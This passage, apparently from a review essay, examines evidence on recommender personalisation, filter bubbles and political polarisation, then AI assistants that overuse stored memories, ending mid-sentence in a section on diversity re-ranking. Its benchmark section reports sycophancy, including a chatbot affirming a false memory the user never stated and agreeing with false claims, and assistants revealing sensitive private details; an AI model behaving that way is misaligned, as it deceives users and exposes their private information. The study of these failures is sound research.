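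Two tests described earlier changed only the data. YouTube added searches to viewing history, and a small study tested an AI agent that read people's records from several services. Neither test measured the variety of what people went on to watch.

A proper test would randomly divide users into at least three groups. One would get no personalisation, one would get recommendations based on a single source, such as viewing history, and one would get recommendations based on viewing, searches and purchases together. The last two would need the same algorithm, catalogue and objective. A fourth group, whose recommendations drew on a longer viewing history but no new sources, would show whether any effect came from the kind of data or the amount.

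The company would also have to train a separate model for each group. With a shared model, one group's clicks would affect the other groups' recommendations, and the differences between groups would shrink. The test would need to run for many months and record both what people saw and what they chose, by item and by category. It should also cover the other services whose records went into the model, because a video feed could become more varied while a shop using the same profile recommended a narrower range of products.

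Such a test would need about 700 listeners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11.5% fall in entropy at the usual 5% significance level, because people's scores varied so much in the Spotify data. Detecting a 1% change, which is closer to the size of the effects at Netflix, would take about 95,000 in each group. Outside researchers could not run a test of that size without a platform's cooperation.

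## Evidence on political views and learning

The filter-bubble hypothesis is mainly a worry about politics and knowledge, so experiments with podcasts can't settle it. It assumes that personalised selection shows people more of what they already agree with, and that seeing more of it changes what they believe. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true.

### From personalisation to like-minded feeds

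Audits of YouTube give the first link mixed support. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. In one, people logged in to their own accounts and clicked on recommendations by a fixed rule, so that their own choices played no part. The recommended videos leaned modestly towards each person's politics and also leaned centre-right for everyone. Another team ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube steered right-wing users towards extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme from one recommendation to the next. In a third audit, accounts with extremist viewing histories switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate too. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of 800 political channels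 in which YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral channels over radical ones.

People also find extreme videos without a recommender. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that many viewers arrive through links on other websites, and that most people who watch extreme channels already subscribe to them.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that Facebook users see a lot from people and pages that share their politics. Personalisation accounts for only part of this, and probably not most of it. Much of the rest presumably comes from users' own choice of friends and pages.

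On X, the algorithm made some feeds less one-sided. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same users. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, 5.4% were conservative in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. However, the algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts by political activists on the user's own side, which fits the over-personalisation hypothesis better.

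### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

The standard benchmark for the second link is a set of experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They changed the feeds of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December and asked these users about their political views during that period.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Their opinions on issues, political knowledge and affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) did not change significantly.

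The other two experiments changed what the ranked feed contained. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In the other, Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andrew Guess, who worked on all three experiments. In all three, the effect on affective polarisation was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations.

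The result for like-minded sources is the most direct evidence against the second link. The chronological feed result is harder to interpret because the feed changed several things at once. It showed users more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concludes that chronological feeds may not improve social media, which is a much narrower claim than saying that ranking has no political effects.

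### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues made recommendations more one-sided and let people choose among them. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and about a week later they used a website that looked like YouTube. It opened with a real video on the same subject, then offered four more from YouTube's recommendations. Participants could watch up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average, and then answered the questions again.

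A "balanced" version of the site offered two videos on each side of the issue. A "slanted" version offered three on the same side as the video the person had just watched and one on the other. Someone choosing at random from the slanted lists would pick a video on the original side 75% of the time at first. Because the slant followed the latest choice, this share would fall to 63%, 56% and 53% over the next three choices. The average over all four choices is 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced lists, so the slant alone should shift choices by about 12 percentage points. The observed shift was 12 points for conservatives and 6 for liberals.

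Opinions moved much less. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Among people who already held liberal or conservative views on the issue, the slanted version's only significant effect was to move conservatives 0.03 further right in the third experiment. In that experiment, it also moved moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Nearly all the other effects on opinions, affective polarisation and trust in the media were indistinguishable from zero.

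The experiments did detect some persuasion, which suggests that the results near zero were not simply due to a weak test. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The effect of the choice of first video was sometimes two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect.

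The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations draw people in by becoming steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme throughout or became more extreme. Both kinds of series had the same effect on opinions.

These results apply to two familiar issues, and people may be easier to persuade about subjects they have rarely considered. The recommendations also did not use anyone's viewing history, so the experiments show the effect of more slanted recommendations, which personalisation supposedly produces, but not the effect of personalisation itself.

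### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues found that a feed could change opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm off and turning it on.

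| Effect, in standard deviations | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

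The accounts that people followed may explain the difference between the columns. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm. If both groups were shown a chronological feed, posts by conservative accounts would be 60% more common for those who had used the algorithm. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps the accounts it led them to follow, so much of its influence may remain. This could also explain why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable political effect.

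Another possible explanation is that the people in the "turning on" column differed from the rest in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. There were only about 1,200 of them, and they had earlier chosen a chronological feed for themselves. They were also somewhat older and more often college-educated, but adjusting for such differences did not change the results.

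The study is stronger evidence that a feed can influence opinion than that a filter bubble can. If a filter bubble had pushed people further towards what they already believed, Democrats should have become more liberal, but their views barely changed. The shift came from Republicans and Independents. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts to both groups and cut posts by news organisations from about 27% of the feed to 11%. An algorithm that favoured the same kinds of posts could have similar effects without using any data about its users.

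### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the tone of people's feeds on X. During the 2024 election campaign, they had 1,256 Democrats and Republicans install a browser extension that could reorder posts as a page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

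The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added hostile posts that matched each person's own politics to another group's feeds. Each group had its own comparison group with unchanged feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
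|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, in surveys within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger (0 to 100), in surveys within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth after the study with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, which makes a shift of two points out of 100 sound large. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true gain from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. The effects were about the same size in both directions even though one change in exposure was four times as large as the other, so it is hard to predict the effect of a different change in exposure.

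The experiment found an effect on affective polarisation, but the 2020 experiments and the study by Gauthier and colleagues did not. A likely reason is that the experiment changed only the hostility in the feed, which is closely related to affective polarisation, whereas a chronological feed changes hostility only incidentally.

### What each experiment changed

People often cite these experiments as if they all tested whether personalisation polarises people.

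| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Change in political views |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Order: newest first instead of ranked | None detected |
| Removal of reshares, 2020 | Sources: no reshared posts | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Sources: about a third less from like-minded ones | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Political slant of recommendations | Little or none |
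| Gauthier and colleagues | The whole algorithm: order, sources and personalisation | Opinions on issues moved right when turned on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostility | Warmth towards the other party changed |

None of these studies changed only personalisation. The two that replaced a ranked feed with a chronological one came closest to doing so, but they also changed how much popular, political and uncivil content people saw. A better test of personalisation would compare two feeds ranked for the same objective, one using each person's own history and the other using only averages across all users.

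The experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that like-minded posts cause polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues cite two earlier field experiments that showed people more content from the other side. Polarisation fell in one and rose in the other. A feed full of civil posts from political allies may do less harm than one full of insults, whether from opponents or from allies about opponents.

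### Learning about imaginary aliens

Guess and colleagues found no change in political knowledge, but adults in an election year already know a good deal about politics. *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, 2025) reports an experiment on people learning a subject from nothing. Participants studied eight invented kinds of crystal-like "alien" that differed in six features, such as brightness and curvature. Grey boxes hid the features until participants clicked to reveal them.

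In the learning phase, participants saw 128 aliens. A control group saw all eight kinds equally often and had to reveal every feature. "Active learners" chose which kinds to study and which features to reveal. For three other groups, an algorithm modelled on YouTube's recommender chose the aliens. It kept a score for each feature:

score = (1 + number of times revealed) ÷ (2 + number of aliens seen)

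Every score started at 0.5. Someone who had revealed brightness on eight of the first ten aliens had a brightness score of 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. The algorithm used these scores to predict how many features the person would reveal on each of 32 available aliens. It then picked one at random from the 12 with the highest predictions, giving more weight to higher predictions. It was therefore designed to increase clicks, much as a video service's recommender is designed to increase watch time, and was not designed to help people learn.

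People shown aliens by the algorithm saw a less even mix and tended to look at fewer features. Everyone then sorted new aliens into kinds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that the main analysis covered 200 people. The personalised groups made more errors than the control group and often felt sure of wrong answers, especially about kinds they had rarely or never seen. The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns* reports that they rarely chose a label they had not met before, although they could have.

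Bahg, Day and Galdo suggest that the overconfidence may arise because people who see only some of an alien's features assume that the hidden ones resemble what they have already learned, so an unfamiliar alien looks familiar.

The evidence for the errors is weaker than the headlines suggest. The researchers compared the hypothesis that personalisation made people less accurate with the hypothesis that it made no difference, using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit the first than the second. On a measure that gives extra weight to consistently mistaking one kind of alien for another, the Bayes factors ranged from about 4 to 30, which is reasonable evidence of harm. For the share of correct answers, they ranged from 1.4 to 10, and for one of the two sets of aliens they never exceeded 2.2, which is close to no evidence either way.

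Each group had only 20 people for each set of aliens. The study found no harm from personalisation with a third set, which was so hard that even the control group confused neighbouring kinds. Results were inconclusive on a separate task in which people judged whether two aliens were the same kind.

The control group also had an advantage because it had to look at every feature. But the active learners could skip features too, and they were about as accurate as the control group. This suggests that the algorithm's selection caused at least some of the harm.

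### From aliens to real subjects

The artificial task is useful because participants had no prior opinions about the aliens, so such opinions cannot explain their errors. But it also removes most of what protects people outside the laboratory. Someone whose video service shows only crime documentaries still knows that comedies exist, and can search, read a book or ask a friend. The participants had no other way to learn about the aliens.

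The final test also covered all eight kinds, including those the algorithm had hidden. Someone who learns four kinds perfectly and never meets the others will score about 50% on such a test but get everything right in daily life. The overconfidence matters most when people must judge something their feed left out. For example, a patient who has read about only one treatment may feel well informed when choosing between three.

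Overconfidence may also depend on whether people know that someone has filtered what they see. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people the same product reviews, but told some that they were reading a summary of all reviews and others that the reviews had been selected to match their preferences. The second group was less confident in their decisions because they wondered what was missing. Participants in the alien experiment did not know how much the algorithm was hiding. The two results are compatible if people correct for a filter only when they know about it, though nobody has tested this in the alien experiment.

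Evidence from real lessons is scarcer. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* describes a randomised trial with 7,750 children in India who used an English-learning app called Freadom. Personalised recommendations in one section of the app raised engagement by 60% in that section and by 14% across the app. Children who read more may well learn more English, but the algorithm in the alien study also optimised for engagement, so the result does not show whether personalisation helped them learn.

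### Short trials, whole societies and small groups

Critics of the reassuring results point out that people use feeds for years, while experiments last for minutes or months. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations every three months would be too small for the 2020 experiments to detect with confidence, but if none of it faded, it would add up to 0.6 standard deviations in five years, a large change.

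Liu and colleagues reply that short exposure is often enough to change opinions. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments published in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, about a fourteenth of the time their own participants spent watching. Many of those experiments found strong effects. Effects can also fade instead of adding up. Piccardi and colleagues found that the changes in anger and sadness people reported while scrolling were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

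This reply works well against the claim that a few slanted videos will radicalise people, but less well against the claim that views change slowly. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. Trials that turn an algorithm off have a further problem, because people keep the accounts they have followed and the views they have formed. Following new users from their first day would help more than running such a trial for longer.

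Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on a whole society. Suppose that ranking for engagement rewards angry politicians, and that their anger makes everyone 5 points colder towards the other party, whether or not they use the feed. Using the feed makes people another 2 points colder. An experiment that compares users with non-users will find only the 2 points, because the other 5 affect both groups. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their experiments used existing videos, but recommendations also influence which videos people make.

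Rewarding angry politicians would be a different mechanism from the filter bubble, because a ranking that was identical for everyone could do it just as well. The experiments can therefore still count against the claim that personalised selection changes the people who see it. They cannot rule out wider effects of social media, because randomising individuals on one platform will not measure them. Researchers would need to compare whole communities, for example by changing the feed for everyone in some towns and not in others.

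A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If slanted recommendations moved 2% of viewers by 0.5 on the scale that Liu and colleagues used, the average would move by 0.01, less than their experiments could reliably detect. Exposure is uneven. In the group for whom Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, the extension moved a mean of 85 posts per person per day but a median of 22, so a minority had far more hostile posts than most.

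Liu and colleagues looked for larger effects in groups defined by age, education, interest in politics and use of YouTube, and found none. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant differences between the groups they had planned to compare. But these categories are broad, and a susceptible group could be small and spread across all of them. The heaviest viewers of extreme channels mostly subscribe to them and already hold hostile views, so their viewing may reflect their beliefs more than it shapes them. This explains why they keep watching but not how they first found the channels, which could have been partly through recommendations.

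Larger general samples may not solve this. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for sessions of this length and suspect they were near the limit of what survey companies can supply. Researchers could instead recruit people who already watch a lot of political video and randomly change the recommendations on those people's accounts. This would reveal more about the people most at risk, but it would raise a harder ethical question because half of them might have to receive a feed the researchers suspect is harmful.

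## Assistants that overuse what they know about a person

An AI assistant can over-personalise in a single answer by using a true fact about someone when the question has little to do with it, whereas a feed narrows what people see over many recommendations. Assistants can do this because many now have memory, which is stored information about a person that they retrieve when they answer. Some keep notes from earlier conversations, and others, such as Google's Personal Intelligence, search the person's emails and photos.

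People do not choose most of what these notes contain. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 1,058 real ChatGPT conversations, in which 2,050 messages led to a memory update. The system started these updates far more often than the user did.

### The faults Google listed

In January 2026, Venkatachary published a list of known faults in Personal Intelligence. One is "tunnel vision", as in the trip to Australia planned around coffee shops. In another example, someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks.

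The facts are right in both examples, but in most of the other faults the assistant draws a wrong conclusion about the person, often from an accurate record.

| Fault | Google's example |
|---|---|
| Taking someone else's tastes for the user's | The user bought heavy metal tickets for a brother, and Gemini suggests more concerts |
| Missing a major life change | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner |
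| Treating a transaction as a completed action | The user returned a book the next day, and Gemini recommends the sequel |
| Overlooking a correction | The user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse |
| Mixing up dates | Gemini says that an application deadline has passed when it is still to come |

The receipt for the concert tickets and the order for the book are both genuine, but Gemini lacks the facts that change what they mean: the tickets were a present, and the book was returned. Better retrieval could find the email about the return, but there may be no record anywhere that the tickets were a gift.

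Finding the second fact is difficult even when a record exists. In *According to Me*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on about four years of personal images, videos and emails. Some questions required combining several records or resolving a conflict between them. On the hardest set, the systems answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly.

Google's list does not include how often any of these faults occurs. To compare systems, researchers have built tests designed to provoke such faults.

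### Irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition

Hu and colleagues released OP-Bench, a benchmark of 1,700 test items, in January 2026. They started with long-running conversations between pairs of people and treated one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. They then used language models to write questions designed to provoke three kinds of failure.

The 418 irrelevance items test whether the chatbot uses personal details in an answer that doesn't need them. Some of these questions have no connection with the user's interests. Others are designed to draw out unneeded details, such as a software engineer asking how to entertain a visiting six-year-old nephew. The 400 sycophancy items test whether the chatbot agrees with a false claim, an extreme moral opinion or a "memory" of something the user never said. The remaining 882 items test for repetition, meaning very similar answers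 to different questions.

A chatbot had stored notes about one user, Evan, that mentioned his children and his efforts to make "healthy swaps". When he asked what role young voters play in elections, the chatbot compared a young person's vote to one of his healthy swaps, then asked whether his kids were following the issues. Another user, Jon, had stored notes about opening a dance studio. When he asked whether the chatbot remembered him considering a gym instead, which he had never mentioned, it replied that of course it did.

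Hu and colleagues tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with two of the systems. One retrieves relevant pieces of past conversations, and the other, MemU, also organises them into a picture of the user. Higher scores mean fewer failures.

| Type of item | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 99.6 | 69.0 | 25.7 |
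| Bait | 95.2 | 40.2 | 22.4 |
| Repetition | 63.5 | 52.8 | 46.3 |
| False claim | 88.6 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
| Extreme moral opinion | 87.8 | 67.0 | 56.2 |
| False memory | 26.4 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered the average score by 26% to 61% across all the models. The exact range is doubtful, because some of the published averages don't follow from the scores for each type of item. Weighting the three kinds of failure equally throughout gives falls of about 32% to 54%, which are still large. Simple retrieval generally lowered scores less than the more elaborate systems did.

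Memory systems contribute to the problem because they almost always retrieve something. Even when a question was unrelated to the user's past conversations, the systems supplied notes, most of which were only weakly relevant to it. For the bait questions, the notes were often close in meaning to the question, so similarity alone was not enough to identify them as unhelpful.

The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text as it produces the next word, but only in Qwen3-8B, a small model. After adjusting for length, they found that the model gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. This is consistent with the failures, but a large attention weight doesn't prove that a particular memory caused a particular answer.

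### Why an assistant without memory is an unfair ideal

An assistant that knows nothing about Evan's children cannot mention them, so it scores almost perfectly on irrelevance without having to judge when they are relevant. It also cannot help him find a holiday that would suit them.

Suppose someone asks 100 questions, 30 of which need personal information.

| Good answers (invented numbers) | Personal questions (30) | General questions (70) | Total |
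|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| With memory | 25 | 56 | 81 |

On a test that used only the general questions, memory would lower the score by 20%, although this person is better off with it. Hu and colleagues recognise this problem and pair OP-Bench with an existing test of recall. With GPT-4o-mini, the MemOS system answered 78% of the recall questions correctly, but its OP-Bench score was about half the model's score without memory. The Mem0 system lost almost as much on OP-Bench but answered only 6% of the recall questions correctly, so a system can over-personalise without having a useful memory.

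The way the researchers chose the questions also exaggerates the problem. Human reviewers compared answers with and without memory, and kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate. They kept 1,700 of the 4,289 questions they reviewed. The researchers also told the chatbots to act as the user's friend and, when relevant, use memories to make the reply "personalized and engaging". OP-Bench is therefore a good way to compare memory systems under conditions that provoke these failures, but it cannot show how often people encounter them in ordinary use.

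The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several were small or cheap even then. Newer models may handle the same memories better, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

### PersonaMem-v3 and its invented lives

PersonaMem-v3, which Jiang and colleagues released in August 2026, tests newer models on a wider range of tasks. Each synthetic user's profile is based on real people's pooled activity. GPT-5.5 generates up to three preferences that might explain each like, long view or other clear signal, and the researchers keep only those that enough other events support.

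GPT-5.5 then uses these preferences to invent a user whose data is spread across Instagram, Facebook, Threads, a chatbot, a companion character and a calendar. It makes up the user's name, career, writing style, messages and conversations, along with sensitive events such as a divorce or surgery. The interests are therefore partly based on real behaviour, but the people and most details of their lives are fictional.

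Assistants have to answer questions, rank posts, carry out tasks and recognise when to leave personal information out. They can use only records from before the request. Some read the whole history of about 400,000 tokens. Others use a much shorter written memory, retrieve individual facts or search the files as an agent would.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, when searching the files. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when reading the whole history. These averages combine very different tasks and scoring methods, so they do not measure how often the assistants fail at ordinary requests.

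Ranking posts for a feed was much harder. The assistant had to order 16 posts, one of which the user would soon respond to positively. Scores on NDCG, counting only the top five places, ranged from about 25 to 35 out of 100. If only that one post earns credit, a random order would score

(1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43 + 0.39) ÷ 16 = 0.18, or 18 out of 100

The assistants did only slightly better than chance. However, each synthetic user's history mixes the activity of at least ten real people, so consecutive posts may reflect different people's tastes, and nobody could predict such a history perfectly. The comparison also includes no conventional recommender, so it cannot show whether one would do better.

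Out-of-date preferences also caused problems, much as Google's list would suggest. A stored fact can match the subject of a question but no longer be true. After a short-term interest such as planning a cruise had ended, GPT-5.5 still relied on the old preference in 25.7% of cases when it used a written memory, and in 51.4% when it retrieved individual facts through Mem0.

An assistant can also use too little personal information. One test checks whether it warns a user who asks about a train to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from JFK, a different airport. Every system scored between 8% and 13% on tests of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed silent in 89% of cases where it had no reason to interrupt, but scored only 10% on cases where a warning was needed.

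### Opposite effects on restraint

Three of the tasks in PersonaMem-v3 measure restraint directly. The assistant has to answer a general question without forcing in personal details, avoid mentioning a sensitive event, and respect a request not to use certain information. Jiang and colleagues compared models that read the full history with the same models using a written memory.

| Model | Restraint with full history | Restraint with written memory |
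|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 69.9% |

Using a written memory instead of the full history made GPT-5.5 slightly less restrained but Gemini much more restrained. The difference for Gemini was greatest with sensitive events, where it revealed private information in 36.6% of cases with the full history and 6.5% with the written memory.

Each model had written its own memory, so the difference might have come from the contents. The researchers tested this by swapping the memories. GPT-5.5 became less restrained with Gemini's memory, while Gemini became more restrained with GPT-5.5's. The paper gives two different sizes for these changes, but their direction is the same in both. GPT-5.5 had therefore written the safer memory, even though it was the model that did worse with a memory than with the full history.

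Adding 40 sensitive posts to the written memory lowered Gemini's restraint score by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed each score by less than a point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Gemini gives too much weight to raw records of sensitive events, and that GPT-5.5 treats anything in a tidy profile as safe to repeat. A company cannot assume that a memory system that makes one model more discreet will do the same for another.

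### What judged scores on partly synthetic lives can show

Researchers who use invented lives know exactly which facts are in the records, when an interest ended and what the user asked the assistant to forget. They can change one part of the record, as with the swapped memories, and see how the answer changes. This would be difficult and often unethical with real people's private lives.

Such tests are much weaker evidence about what people would mind. GPT-5.5 wrote the invented lives in PersonaMem-v3 and also checked the quality of the test items, passing 96.6% on average. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with its decisions 89.1% of the time. This offers little reassurance, because two judges who each passed 96.6% of items at random would agree about 93% of the time.

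Language models also score many of the answers in both benchmarks. In OP-Bench, the judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.68 with human ratings, which is good enough to find large differences between systems. But the human raters were also judging answers to someone else's questions, and because the users are fictional, they can't report whether they found a remark about their children charming or irritating.

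### What people say about their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to judge answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one without any. The instructions for using the memories varied.

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
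|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People had no clear preference for memory under the first two instructions and tended to dislike it under the third. The results again depended on the model. Under the second instruction, people preferred the answer with memory more often for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the answer without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

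The researchers selected pairs in which memory had substantially changed the answer, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. People's judgements were also unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time.

The study also gives a reason to distrust automatic judges. Among pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time. A judge given detailed criteria for good memory use matched people's choices in only 59.6% of cases, while always choosing the answer without memory would have matched 55%. If the judges in other benchmarks have the same bias, those benchmarks may rate assistants with memory higher than users would.

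A longer experiment found few effects, good or bad. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots and had them ask it for relationship advice every day for five days. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, one had a profile based on a survey, and one had no personal information. People noticed the personalisation, but it made no significant difference to how useful, appropriate or creepy they found the chatbot.

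Both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice after the first session, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey profile. The chatbot with memory had no stored facts on the first day, but it already had instructions to personalise its answers, so those instructions alone may have caused the drop.

The experiment is reassuring about whether people find personalisation creepy, but it hardly tests the problem of assistants bringing up irrelevant details. Every conversation was about relationships, so what someone had said the day before was often useful. The researchers also designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

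People may also feel better understood without getting better advice. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from a wearable device. About 41% of its users praised its tailored responses, compared with 14% of those whose chatbot lacked this memory. Users of the chatbot with memory also tended to feel better understood, but they did not rate its recommendations as better.

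*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) interviewed 20 people who used ChatGPT for software development. They generally liked its memory when it saved them effort on a continuing project, but they disliked it when personal information from one conversation turned up in an unrelated one. Some wanted to keep memories about a project separate from memories about themselves.

*Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI companions, for whom a shared history is much of the appeal. One described a role-play character repeating a gesture from an earlier scene, putting the user's hand in his pocket, without mentioning that it had happened before. Participants also wanted memories to suit the mood of the conversation. Trying to close a subject or start afresh suggests that a person may not want to hear about it again, however accurately the assistant remembers it.

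## Ways to limit over-personalisation, and whether they work

Users can ask a service to stop showing them a subject, but few people use such controls, and the effect may not last. The service can also change how it ranks items for everyone, and the law can require it to offer people a choice.

### Re-ranking a list for variety

The simplest change leaves the recommender's predictions alone and reorders its results. The best-known method is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed for search results in 1998. It builds a list one item at a time, always adding the item with the highest

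score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already on the list

Relevance is the recommender's own prediction, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much relevance counts.

Suppose a viewer likes crime documentaries and λ is 0.7. Any two of the documentaries have a similarity of 0.8, the crime drama has a similarity of 0.4 to each documentary, and the baking show has a similarity of 0 to all the others.

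| Programme (invented numbers) | Relevance | Score for 1st place | Score for 2nd place | Score for 3rd place | Score for 4th place | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary A | 0.9 | **0.63** | – | – | – | 1 |
| Documentary B | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.32 | **0.32** | – | 3 |
| Documentary C | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Crime drama | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 4 |
| Baking show | 0.5 | 0.35 | **0.35** | – | – | 2 |

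Once documentary A is on the list, documentary B's score falls to 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the baking show ranks above it. If the screen shows only three programmes, the viewer sees two documentaries and a baking show instead of three documentaries. The average relevance of the programmes shown falls from 0.8 to 0.73. Raising λ to 0.9 would restore the original order.

The method treats all variety as equally good. If a recovering gambler's old habits still give betting tips a high relevance score, the formula may move them up the list because they differ from the other items.

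### Matching the mix of a person's interests

Harald Steck of Netflix proposed in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018) that a list of recommendations should reflect a person's interests in proportion to their viewing history. If 70% of the films someone has watched are romances and 30% are action films, a calibrated list of ten has seven romances and three action films.

A recommender that aims only for accuracy tends to crowd out a person's smaller interests. If someone's next film is a romance 70% of the time and another genre 30% of the time, a system that always predicts romance is right 70% of the time. A system that predicts each genre in proportion is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A service that caters to both interests can therefore score lower on offline accuracy tests.

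Steck's method looks for the list with the highest

score = (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a genre's share of the person's history, q is its share of the list, and the sum runs over all genres. A higher λ now gives more weight to the mix. The sum is 0 for seven romances and three action films, and 0.15 for nine and one. For ten romances it would be infinite, so Steck blends a little of p into q. With a 1% blend, the sum is about 1.1.

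Calibration suits the chess enthusiast, whose list could stay entirely about chess. But it matches the list to the person's history, so if a service has stopped showing astronomy to someone who would enjoy it, a calibrated list won't include any either. Designers can add a small share of every genre to the target mix, which is a form of exploration. They would still need a separate rule for the gambler, whose history would otherwise put betting back in the list.

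### A cap on unwanted items

Neither method limits how often a feed shows people things they don't want. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, propose a way to do this for any recommender without retraining it. The service chooses a maximum share of unwanted items, α, where "unwanted" means that the person would flag the item with a button such as "Do not recommend". It then shows only items that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, it takes past records from n users and finds the lowest value at which

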